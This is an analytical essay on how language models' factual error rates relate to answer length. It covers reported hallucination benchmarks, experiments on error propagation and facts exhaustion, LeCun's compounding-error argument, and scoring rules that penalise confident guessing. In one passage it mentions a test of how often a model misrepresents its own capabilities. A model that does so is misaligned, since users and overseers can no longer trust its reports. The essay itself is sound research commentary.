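The predictions are three to six times too high, partly because responses vary in length, which makes a prediction based on the average length slightly too high. Clustering of wrong claims in a few responses would also lower the measured rate, but it probably can't account for the whole gap. For gpt-5-thinking, wrong claims average 0.34 per response. If they all fell within 4.8% of responses, those responses would average about seven wrong claims each, nearly as many as the total number of claims in a typical response. More plausibly, many of the wrong claims were minor errors, which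 count in the first column but not in the last.

The figures for the next models look quite different. The news site Aigazine reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking got 0.8% of claims wrong and had a major error in 5.8% of responses. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) presents the results in charts and explains that a language model with web access graded replies to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. As in the GPT-5 chart, the claim-level figure counts any factual error, but the response-level figure counts only major ones. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking's hallucination rate with browsing was below 1% in each of five subject areas, including law, finance and academic essays, which fits the 0.8%.

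We can work out how many independent claims would connect the two numbers:

n = ln(1 − 0.058) / ln(1 − 0.008) ≈ 7.4

That is close to the 7.5 claims per response implied by the 2025 chart for gpt-5-thinking, but the match is only weak evidence for the view because the two rates count different errors. If only half of the wrong claims were major errors, the major-error rate would be 0.4% per claim, and it would take about 15 independent claims to reach 5.8%. The calculation supports the view only if nearly every error was major and the responses contained seven or eight claims.

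Aigazine's figures for the older GPT-5 Thinking, 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of responses, are another reason for caution. The earlier chart showed 4.5% and 4.8%, so the claim-level rate fell by three quarters while the response-level rate rose by half. The same calculation gives about 1.1 independent claims per response for the earlier pair and 6.9 for the later one. A change in the model alone is unlikely to explain this. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures come from the latest versions of older models, and the prompts, the grader or the threshold for a major error may also have changed.

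Other reported figures are even harder to use. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025) repeats Mashable's report of an average hallucination rate of 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, which falls when the model can browse. Assuming 7.5 independent claims per response, about 1.5% of claims are wrong if the 10.9% is a share of responses. If it is a share of claims, about 58% of responses contain an error.

Relative improvements can also mislead, because their effect on a whole answer depends on the earlier error rate. *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* (Peters) gives the company's figure of 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance. If 2% of claims had been wrong before, such a cut would lower the share of answers with at least one wrong claim from 45% to 25%, assuming 30 independent claims per answer. If 10%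 had been wrong, the share would fall only from 96% to 77%.

### The newest models

OpenAI tested its more recent GPT-6 Astra on different prompts. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, and reports how often Astra's response contained any error and how often Astra repeated the flagged one. OpenAI reports substantially fewer errors than with GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, but neither measure is a claim-level rate, so neither can be used in the formula. OpenAI also warns that error rates on these prompts should be much higher than in ordinary use. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, likewise lists only user-flagged cases under hallucinations.

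OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark". This benchmark may not measure factual accuracy in the usual sense. OpenAI lists it under alignment, and the post also describes a test in which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities. The two may well be the same test, since 12.2 is about 2.9 times 4.2.

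Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that these scores also changed after publication. Within hours, Astra's rate dropped from 4.2% to 2% and Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4%, before both returned to their original values. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that the company had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimates. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. A variation of a few points is about as large as Astra's whole error rate, though it would matter little for a score near 50%.

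### Why short questions can look harder

Models often do worse on tests of short answers than on tests of long ones, which is an obvious objection to the idea that hallucination is worse in long answers. OpenAI's web article *Why language models hallucinate* reports that gpt-5-thinking-mini gave wrong answers to 26% of SimpleQA questions and o4-mini to 75%. Both models also appear in OpenAI's 2025 chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, which shows how seven models did on two long-answer tests, the versions of LongFact about concepts and about specific objects. No model had a hallucination rate above 10% on either version, and gpt-5-thinking's rates were 1.1% and 1.4%.

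The difference is even larger if we treat abstention the same way for both formats. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions and answered 26% incorrectly, so it was wrong on more than half of the questions it attempted. The LongFact rates already exclude abstentions, because they cover only the claims a model made.

The two tests use very different material, so this does not show that a model becomes more accurate when it writes more. Wei and colleagues wanted SimpleQA to remain difficult, so the question writers checked answers from four OpenAI models and kept a question only if at least one answer was wrong. A model's error rate on SimpleQA therefore doesn't measure how often it is wrong about ordinary short questions.

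This kind of selection can greatly raise measured error rates. Suppose four models each get 20% of a writer's draft questions wrong, independently of one another. At least one model fails on 59% of the questions (1 − 0.8⁴), and the writer keeps those. Each model's error rate on the final test is then 0.20/0.59, or 34%, although no model has become less accurate. If all four models instead fail on the same questions, the final test contains only those, and each model gets every one wrong. Later models did not take part in the selection, but they were trained on similar text, so many of the same questions are probably hard for them too.

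LongFact's selection works in the opposite direction. GPT-4 wrote its prompts, and they mostly concern topics that many web pages cover. The tested model can also leave out details it would get wrong, such as the 18-month results of the IRIS trial, whereas a short question can test them directly. If a model can correctly answer 60 of 100 possible short questions, each about a different fact, it will score about 60% on a random sample of them. But it could write a 12-claim answer using only those 60 facts and score 100% for precision.

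OpenAI's chart suggests how much the topic matters even when all the answers are long. Every model had a higher hallucination rate on biographies from the FActScore test than on either version of LongFact. The rate on biographies was 3.7% for gpt-5-thinking. Another model had rates of 2.3% and 9.6% on the two versions of LongFact but 37.7% on biographies. Fan and colleagues also cite earlier research that found more hallucination about subjects without a Wikipedia page. They drew half of their own research questions from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000, so that models could not succeed on famous work alone.

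Search makes both tests much easier. According to Fan and colleagues, GPT-4o Search Preview reached 90% on SimpleQA, and GPT-5-thinking's 95.1% is close to the highest score possible given the test's few faulty questions. On long answers with search, gpt-5-thinking's hallucination rate was only slightly higher on biographies (1.0%) than on LongFact (0.7% and 0.8%), according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. Since both tests mostly require facts stated outright on a web page, these results don't show how well search works when a claim depends on the details of a scientific paper.

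Comparing scores from different tests therefore cannot show whether a claim is less reliable in a long answer. A fair comparison would ask the same model for the same facts in both formats, check them against the same evidence and count omissions the same way. If the model got the same share of facts wrong each time, the number of claims would be enough to explain the extra errors in long answers. If it got a larger share wrong in the long format, something about answering at length would have to be making individual claims less reliable. The closest test so far is by ul Islam and colleagues. Almost every model they tested did worse when it had to give five facts together, and the number of claims alone cannot explain that difference.

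## The view that claims get less reliable as an answer grows

If answering at length makes individual claims less reliable, the thirtieth claim in an answer should be wrong more often than the first. Two of the five explanations would have this effect: error propagation, in which early mistakes lead to later ones, and facts exhaustion, in which the model uses up what it knows best.

If early errors propagate, correcting one should improve the rest of the answer, and inserting one should make it worse. If the model is running out of knowledge, neither change should have any effect, but asking for less detail on each topic should help. A long stretch of earlier text may also make the model less reliable, whether or not that text is true.

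### Snowballing

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known demonstration of error propagation. The researchers wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions, one set each on whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. These questions take several steps to work out, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 nearly always answered "yes" or "no" first and explained afterwards. ChatGPT answered about 40% correctly and GPT-4 about 17%.

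The wrong answers came with false justifications. GPT-4 wrote, for example, that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. When the researchers asked in a new session whether 13 is a factor of 9677, it correctly answered no. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false justifications in this way, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues called this pattern snowballing, in which a model commits to an early mistake and then makes others that it could have avoided.

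Ignorance can't explain errors that a model recognises when shown them separately. But the experiment's design made the later errors almost inevitable. Every number in the first set was prime, so any attempt to justify "not prime" had to include a false factor. The experiment shows models defending a wrong answer, which is different from a wrong detail in one paragraph causing errors in the next. Zhang and colleagues only hypothesised that errors spread through open-ended text. They also found that telling the models to reason before answering removed the errors on the senator questions and most of those on primes. Many current models reason first by default, so snowballing in its original form is probably much rarer now.

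Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, tested the idea on factual answers. They collected 111 replies to SimpleQA questions in which a model had stated a wrong fact and built at least one further claim on it. Of these replies, 72 came from a small model, ALLaM-2-7B, and the rest came from two other models. The researchers replaced the wrong fact with the right one and let the model continue. The share of replies with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

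A control experiment complicates the reading of this result as propagation. Inserting a different wrong fact helped just as much as inserting the correct one. It left 61% of the continuations free of errors, compared with 55% after the correct fact, a difference well within chance. When the models got the question again on its own, they answered correctly on only 2 of the 111 items. Sadi and colleagues suggest that any substitution may break a chain of elaboration, or that some of the later claims were separate inventions. Selection probably contributed too, because they had picked replies that made further claims after an error, and almost any fresh continuation of such a reply would tend to look better. On obscure facts like these, correcting the first error still left about half of the replies with another one.

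### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a much more general argument in a set of lecture slides, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024). He supposed that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. He concluded that this is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

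This is the formula for independent errors again, applied to tokens instead of claims. It gives a much lower chance that the whole answer is correct, because an answer has many more tokens than claims. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that with a 1% error rate per token, an answer has a 50% chance of being correct after about 70 tokens. At 0.1%, the chance falls to 50% after about 700 tokens, or roughly a page of text.

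The same algebra can support a more hopeful reading. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to ask how many steps a model can complete before its chance of a perfect record drops to *s*. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the answer is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Cutting an already small error rate by 90% makes tasks about ten times as long feasible, so a gain that looks tiny on a short test can matter a great deal in a long task.

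According to Miranda, LeCun's argument assumes that the error rate is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that a model never recovers once it has gone wrong. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. But PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he repeated his conclusion in September 2025.

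The third assumption matters most here because it implies that everything after the first error is wrong, which would make later claims much less reliable than earlier ones. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a formal treatment, keeps a version of this assumption in which later tokens cannot undo an earlier error. This assumption suits a proof or a computer program, where one bad step can invalidate the whole, but is less suited to a list of facts. If a model misreports the response rate in the IRIS trial, its statement that imatinib inhibits KIT is still true.

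Miranda proposes comparing LeCun's formula with a model that allows recovery. Suppose an answer that is on track goes wrong at the next step with probability *a*, and one that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability *r*. The chance of being off track then rises until it levels off at a / (a + r). If *a* is 2% and *r* is 20%, that limit is about 9%, and the chance nearly reaches it within a dozen steps. Without recovery, the chance would climb towards 100%.

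Others object that most tokens are not real opportunities for error. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide the *n* tokens of an answer into *k* key ones, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and the rest, which grammar and context largely determine:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Arbuzov and colleagues cite research in which only about 9% of tokens depended strongly on distant context, and they expect *k* to grow more slowly than the answer, or even to stop growing. If it stops growing, a longer answer would be no riskier than a shorter one. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured *k* and the two error rates together. *k* also seems unlikely to level off in a research answer, where each new trial, mutation or percentage is another chance to be wrong.

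The results often cited as evidence of exponential decay do not always show it. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) re-examines five of the papers behind this claim. In one, on multiplication, accuracy drops from 59% with three-digit numbers to 4% with four-digit ones, which is too steep a drop for any constant error rate per step to explain. In others, the number of pieces of information that a model must combine predicts failure better than length does.

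### Conditioning on a record of mistakes

LeCun's formula treats the error rate as fixed. Sinha and colleagues found that it can rise as a model works through a long task. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers. In every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. This needs no outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even the best model in the first experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

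Accumulated errors explain part of that, but accuracy on individual turns fell too. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake could not lower later scores through arithmetic alone. To find the cause, they rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors they put in, the worse the models did at turn 100. With an error-free record, models of over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100, so length alone had little effect on their accuracy, but they still got worse when the record contained mistakes.

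Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and argue that a model trained to predict the likeliest continuation treats a record full of mistakes as a pattern to continue. Asking models to verify their own answers did not fully solve the problem, but removing the earlier turns from the context helped. Qwen3 models that reason before each reply did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. It is less clear that this protection extends to a long essay, since a model may reason once and then write the whole text with its own earlier sentences in context.

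*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) reports a similar effect within single outputs, and with newer models. It tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks with one exact answer, such as multiplying matrices or predicting what a program will print. Accuracy was higher early in the output than late. When 15% of the earlier items were wrong, the next was right only about half the time.

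Some of that decline may come from the scoring. Amit and colleagues compared outputs with the answer key position by position, so if a model skips one item, most of what follows can count as wrong. In a more informative controlled experiment, they had the model replace each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner (A with T, C with G), a task in which no part of the correct answer depends on any other part. They corrupted or corrected earlier items and had the model produce a later one again. Corruption lowered its accuracy and correction raised it, though by less. The share of errors in the whole preceding output mattered about twice as much as the share in the last ten items. Length had a separate effect, but 95% of it had appeared after about 67 items.

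### What happens when GPT-4o writes more

Zhao and colleagues studied factual prose, which is closer to an account of a drug than running totals or DNA letters are. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, at requested lengths from 100 to 500 words. Factual precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500 in the biographies, and from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500 in the descriptions.

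These averages understate the change, because a 500-word answer includes its own first 100 words. Suppose that the number of claims is proportional to the number of words, and that the opening of a long biography is as accurate as a short biography. The added 400 words must then have a precision of

(5 × 90.5 − 94.5) / 4 = 89.5%

The same calculation gives 96.6% for the descriptions. For the biographies, the 200-word result allows a finer division.

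| Part of a 500-word biography | Implied precision |
|---|---|
| Words 1 to 100 | 94.5% |
| Words 101 to 200 | 89.9% |
| Words 201 to 500 | 89.4% |

The error rate almost doubles after the first 100 words and then barely changes. This is only approximate, because the longer biographies are separate texts, not extensions of the shorter ones. But the pattern is similar in another of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, which scored answers by sentence. Precision was 97.1% in the first sentence, 92.0% in the second and 90.8% across all sentences after the first.

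A drop followed by a plateau does not fit LeCun's view that no model can undo its errors. The error rate was 5.5% over 100 words and 9.5% over 500 words. If every mistake made all later claims wrong, the rate over 500 words would have been about 23%.

The number of wrong claims rises partly because longer answers make more claims and partly because their precision is lower. If GPT-4o makes 12 claims per 100 words, a 100-word biography has 0.66 wrong claims on average and a 500-word one has 5.7. At a steady error rate of 5.5%, the longer biography would have 3.3. The extra claims therefore account for 52% of the increase and the lower precision for 48%. In the descriptions, the split is 56% to 44%. These shares do not depend on the assumed 12 claims per 100 words.

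The decline in precision matters much less to anyone who wants answers with no errors at all. Even at a steady error rate of 5.5% per claim, about 97% of 60-claim biographies would contain at least one error if errors were independent.

### Propagation or exhaustion?

Zhao and colleagues then looked for the cause, using only GPT-4o's biographies. They first marked every claim right or wrong and measured how strongly each mark correlated with the marks one, two or more claims later. The correlation was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and near zero for claims further apart.

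If *p* is the error rate and *ρ* is the correlation between neighbouring claims, the chance of an error is p + ρ(1 − p) after a wrong claim and p(1 − ρ) after a right one. With *p* at 9.5% and *ρ* at 0.1, those chances are about 19% and 9%. A claim is therefore about twice as likely to be wrong if the one before it was wrong, and this effect fades over later claims. The earlier error may not cause even this increase, because neighbouring claims often come from the same sentence and concern the same obscure episode.

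Next, the researchers planted errors, such as changing Harrison Ford's birth date in a biography from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and had GPT-4o write the rest again. These errors cut precision in the first sentence from 97.1% to 83.0%. Precision in the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and precision over everything after the first sentence rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%.

They also tested whether length alone reduces precision. GPT-4o wrote a section of 100 to 500 words on a person's early or personal life, then a 200-word section on the person's career. Precision in the career section stayed between about 92.3% and 92.8%, however long the first section was.

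In the last experiment, GPT-4o wrote 400 words either on one topic or split equally between two. Its precision was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points lower when it wrote on one topic. For early life and career, for example, precision was 86.0% with one topic and 88.3% with two. Depth seems to predict reliability better than length does. Precision was 82.5% in 400-word texts only about either early life or personal life, compared with 90.5% in longer biographies that could cover a whole life.

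Zhao and colleagues conclude that facts exhaustion is the main cause. Their experiments support this explanation over the alternatives they tested, but only indirectly, because they measured GPT-4o's output, not its stored knowledge. A word target makes a model keep writing even if it would otherwise have stopped. In addition, some later claims marked as errors may be true but hard to confirm.

One of Zhao and colleagues' examples doesn't fit well with the explanation that the model runs out of facts. A 200-word biography of Nisar Ahmad Kakru, an Indian judge, gives 2009 as the year he became chief justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court, which Zhao and colleagues mark as an error. The 100-word version dates his term from February 2010. GPT-4o had not run out of facts about the appointment, but it gave a different date in the longer biography.

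The planted errors did no lasting harm in the biographies but considerable harm in the running totals and DNA sequences, perhaps because they made up a smaller share of the text in the biographies. A biography with a false birth date is still mostly true, whereas Sinha and colleagues could fill the whole record with mistakes. If so, self-conditioning should matter little for a model whose claims are 95% right. It could matter more for a weak model, or for a topic so obscure that many of the early claims are wrong.

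### Five facts at once

Ul Islam and colleagues found that models did worse on a combined request for five facts than on separate questions. Running out of things to say cannot easily explain this result, because the combined request names all five facts. The researchers suggest instead that handling several requests at once imposes a growing load on the model.

Their benchmark, SLAQ, covers 600 topics from 15 Wikipedia categories, half from among the most viewed pages and half from among the least viewed. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote five questions and one combined request for each topic, covering 3,000 facts in total. The researchers checked everything by hand and found faults in 77 items. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the answers and agreed with a human annotator in 92% of cases for short answers and 95% for long ones.

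In the combined answers, accuracy fell by about five points with each position in the request, from 51.3% for the first fact to 30.1% for the fifth. It also varied with the preceding answers. Accuracy was 45% after a right answer and 57% after four right answers in a row, compared with about 30% after a wrong answer and 24% after three wrong ones. ul Islam and colleagues interpret this pattern as momentum, in which right answers make the next more likely to be right and wrong answers make further errors more likely.

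Differences between topics could produce the same runs without any momentum. Suppose a model gets 60% of facts right on half of the topics and 20% on the other half, and no answer affects any other. After four right answers in a row, the topic is almost certainly one of the easier ones, so the fifth answer has a nearly 60% chance of being right. The table compares this hypothetical case with the measurements.

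| Preceding answers | Next answer right, measured | Next answer right, no momentum |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong | 30% | 33% |
| Four right | 57% | 60% |
| One right | 45% | 50% |
| Three wrong | 24% | 24% |

The match is close enough that the runs are not evidence of propagation, especially because the researchers deliberately mixed popular and obscure topics. Zhao and colleagues' correlation of 0.1 does not have this problem, because they compared each claim with the average for its own biography. That is probably why their effect is so much weaker.

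The decline by position is also hard to interpret. A model that writes questions from a Wikipedia article may well begin with the central fact and move on to details, which would make the fifth question harder in any format. The overall scores are some evidence of this. If all five positions were equally hard and the combined format did no harm to the first fact, the models would average about 51% on the separate questions, but most scored between 30% and 50%. Scores by position for the separate questions would show how much of the decline comes from difficulty, but ul Islam and colleagues don't report them. They also count a fact as wrong if the long answer leaves it out, so some of the decline may be omission, not hallucination.

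The lower overall score on combined requests is stronger evidence because it compares the same facts in both formats, although it too includes omissions. The researchers also studied how a model could answer a question correctly in only one format. They switched off internal components of four small Qwen models, one at a time, to find which ones an answer depended on. Facts that a model got right in both formats relied on more similar components than facts it got right in only one. Measures of this similarity could predict which group a fact belonged to with up to 78% accuracy.

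That fits the idea that a combined request makes the model retrieve the same fact in a different and less reliable way. But in the second group one of the two answers is wrong, and a model would presumably use somewhat different components to write a different answer anyway. Combining requests also doesn't always make answers less reliable. GPT-4o was more precise on two topics than on one, perhaps because two broad topics may be easier to handle than five specific questions, or because a larger model may handle combined requests better.

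### Errors near the end of long outputs

Summarising offers another test, because the model is given the source text and does not depend on memory. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, found that errors were still more common near the end. They had models write summaries of up to 30% of the original length, divided each summary into five parts and scored how well the source supported the claims in each part. For Llama 3.1 8B and documents of about 8,000 tokens, the score fell from 0.76 in the first part to 0.61 in the last. Scores also declined in 45-sentence summaries of research papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, falling below 0.5 near the end.

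Mistral 7B showed little or no decline, and the first part of its summaries was often the worst. Human-written summaries of news articles dipped in reliability in the middle and then recovered, so summaries don't necessarily get less reliable towards the end. Yang and colleagues think the cause may be attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it chooses the next one. As the summaries grew, most of the models attended more to their own text and less to the document, while Mistral did not. When the researchers had Llama summarise a document in pieces and then merge the results, the gap between the last part and the rest shrank from 10.3 points to 2.0.

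Comparing a few models cannot establish that attention is the cause. The scoring may also exaggerate the decline, because Yang and colleagues compare each claim with one piece of the source at a time. A closing sentence that accurately combines several findings could therefore score badly.

Studies of images and fiction also suggest that length itself is not the cause. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) examines models that describe pictures. When the researchers cropped a picture to about a third of its area, or supplied two sentences of description and asked for other details, the false statements came earlier. Both changes left the models with less to describe, so this is the result we would expect if errors come from running out of things to say.

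*Lost in Stories* (2026) reports that the number of contradictions in long stories grows roughly in proportion to length, so the rate per page stays about constant. *ConWriter* (2026) likewise found that the density of such errors does not always rise in longer stories. If contradictions led to further contradictions, the rate should rise. Even if they didn't, it might be expected to rise, because a story with twice as many statements has about four times as many pairs that could conflict. Running out of facts is no reason to expect a rise, however, because a model can't run out of them when it is inventing a story.

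### When one claim is a premise for the next

On balance, the evidence from factual prose favours exhaustion, where the model runs out of facts it knows well, over propagation, where early errors cause later ones. But a birth date is a weak test of propagation, because little else in a biography depends on it. GPT-4o can get Harrison Ford's birthday wrong and still describe his films correctly. In a scientific explanation, each step often depends on the one before it.

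Suppose a model writes that imatinib binds outside the enzyme's ATP pocket, as a newer leukaemia drug called asciminib does. The model will probably then explain that imatinib stops the enzyme by changing its shape from a distance, when it actually blocks the pocket. It may add that the T315I mutation, which lies in the pocket, should not cause resistance. Each later claim follows sensibly from the one before, but all three are false of imatinib. If the model had instead misstated the 18-month response rate, that error would not have affected its account of the mechanism.

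Which remedies are likely to help also depends on why the claims become less reliable. If the model has run out of facts, a shorter answer or more sources should help. If later sentences build on a false premise, correcting only the premise afterwards leaves the errors that followed from it, so the premise has to be checked before the model continues.

None of the experiments above establishes how common such chains are in scientific answers. Sadi and colleagues chose errors that later claims depended on, but in answers to trivia questions. Amit and colleagues tested recent models, but on procedural tasks. Yang and colleagues used scientific papers, but mostly tested models of 7 or 8 billion parameters that were given the text. Fan and colleagues observed hallucination rates rising during a conversation, which could reflect propagation or simply harder follow-up questions.

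A more direct test would repeat Zhao and colleagues' planted-error experiment on scientific explanations written by a current model. One version would alter a premise, such as where imatinib binds, and another would alter an isolated detail, such as a response rate. If error propagation matters in scientific answers, the false premise should cause more errors in the rest of the answer than the false detail.

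## The view that training rewards full answers over withheld ones

A model that has run out of reliable facts may keep writing because training and testing reward a full answer more than a cautious one. Kalai and colleagues make the best-known version of this argument, mainly about short questions.

Kalai and colleagues begin with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the researchers expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", but they argue that the usual tests discourage this.

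Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by declining, so guessing always gives a higher average score. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks grade answers strictly right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to mark responses from 1 to 10, but its marking guide suggests that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

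Extending the argument from tests to training is an inference, but some training research supports it. *HALLUHARD*, by Fan and colleagues, cites a warning that reinforcement fine-tuning, which adjusts a model towards answers that earn a high score, can make the model less likely to refuse unanswerable questions. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) points out that a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for everything else does not encourage a model to learn when to decline.

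### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where *t* is a confidence threshold stated in the question. If a model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

Answering has an expected score above zero exactly when *p*, the model's probability of being correct, is greater than the threshold *t*. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, 75% requires 3 points and 90% requires 9. With a threshold of 75%, a model that is only 60% sure that imatinib inhibits BCR-ABL would lose 0.6 points on average by answering. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream tests to adopt such penalties, because a few specialised hallucination tests cannot outweigh the many tests that reward guessing.

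Developers can build the same idea into training. The KnowRL method gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected score than declining when the model's chance of being right is above two thirds. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained models with KnowRL and four other published methods. KnowRL worked with some settings, but the model collapsed into refusing when trained with the learning rate in KnowRL's released code or without a preparatory training stage. *To Answer or to Abstain* tries to prevent this by giving more credit for declining questions the model would probably get wrong, and less credit for declining when the model does so too often overall.

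### Rankings that penalise guesses

At least one prominent test already penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience*, by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at the testing company Artificial Analysis, introduced 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and science. The net score runs from −100 to 100. Each wrong answer cancels out a right one and declining is neutral, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. The best model at launch, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. By early September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard.

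The company has since replaced the test with a 3,000-question version that leaves out questions most models could answer. In early November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the leaderboard for the new version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, so it would have ranked first on a test that counted only right answers. Its net score implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, while Gemini's figures imply that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong.

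The leaderboard also reports a "hallucination rate", which has an unusual definition:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

The denominator leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. It was 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and the other figures imply about 69% for Fable 5.1. Learning more can raise a model's rate. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20 has a rate of 50%. If it then learns the answers to ten of the questions it declined, its rate rises to 67%, although it gives no more wrong answers. A model that knows almost nothing can also have a very low rate. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate on the September leaderboard, at 1%.

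Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, although Astra's accuracy was second only to that of Claude Fable 5.2. Guessing therefore remains common on short questions too, but the test can at least measure and penalize it. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on these questions now makes up 10% of the company's overall index of model intelligence, and avoiding hallucination makes up another 5%.

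### Scoring a long answer

The same rule works badly when applied to a long answer as a whole. If one false claim makes the whole answer wrong, the earlier example of 30 independent claims with a 2% error rate has only a 55% chance of being right. With a 75% threshold, the model should withhold that answer and any other with more than 14 such claims. Withholding the 30-claim answer would deprive the reader of more than 29 true claims on average.

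*Only Say What You Know* tested methods that make a model either answer or abstain. On five long-answer tests, the average score fell from 60.6 to 37.9 for Qwen3-4B and from 61.5 to 24.2 for Llama-3.1-8B. Part of the fall comes from the measure, F1@K, which gives an empty answer zero. But an empty answer would also be of little use to someone who asked for an explanation of imatinib.

In a long answer, a model has to withhold individual claims. If it is unsure of the 76% response rate in the IRIS trial, it can leave the figure out, write "most patients", or give the figure with a warning. A checker that goes claim by claim might give no credit for the omission, full credit for the vague version, and the same mark for the figure with or without a warning. The scoring rule would need to assign a score to each option, whereas someone grading short answers only has to recognise "I don't know".

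If we ignore hedges, the rule for single questions has a simple counterpart. Give one point for each correct claim and subtract *λ* points for each wrong one. Adding a claim with probability *p* of being right changes the expected score by p − λ(1 − p), which is positive when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

Suppose a model could make twelve claims about imatinib. It is 99% sure of one, 97% sure of five, 85% sure of three, 60% sure of two and 30% sure of the last, and these confidences are accurate. The table shows which claims it should include under different scoring rules.

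| Scoring rule | Claims included | Expected correct | Expected wrong | Expected precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage only (λ = 0) | 12 | 9.9 | 2.1 | 82% |
| λ = 1 (threshold 50%) | 11 | 9.6 | 1.4 | 87% |
| λ = 3 (threshold 75%) | 9 | 8.4 | 0.6 | 93% |
| λ = 9 (threshold 90%) | 6 | 5.8 | 0.2 | 97% |
| Precision only | 1 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 99% |

If training rewards only coverage, every guess is worth including, even one that is probably false, whereas rewarding only precision leaves a single safe sentence, such as "Imatinib treats leukaemia." A penalty λ for false claims gives results in between, but the right size depends on the reader. A student may accept λ = 1, while a doctor choosing a treatment may want λ = 9.

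The rule also treats all claims as equally useful. The statement that leukaemia is a cancer earns a full point however high the penalty is, so a model can always improve its score by adding another obvious truth. A model can't do this on a short question, where it earns points only for answering what was asked.

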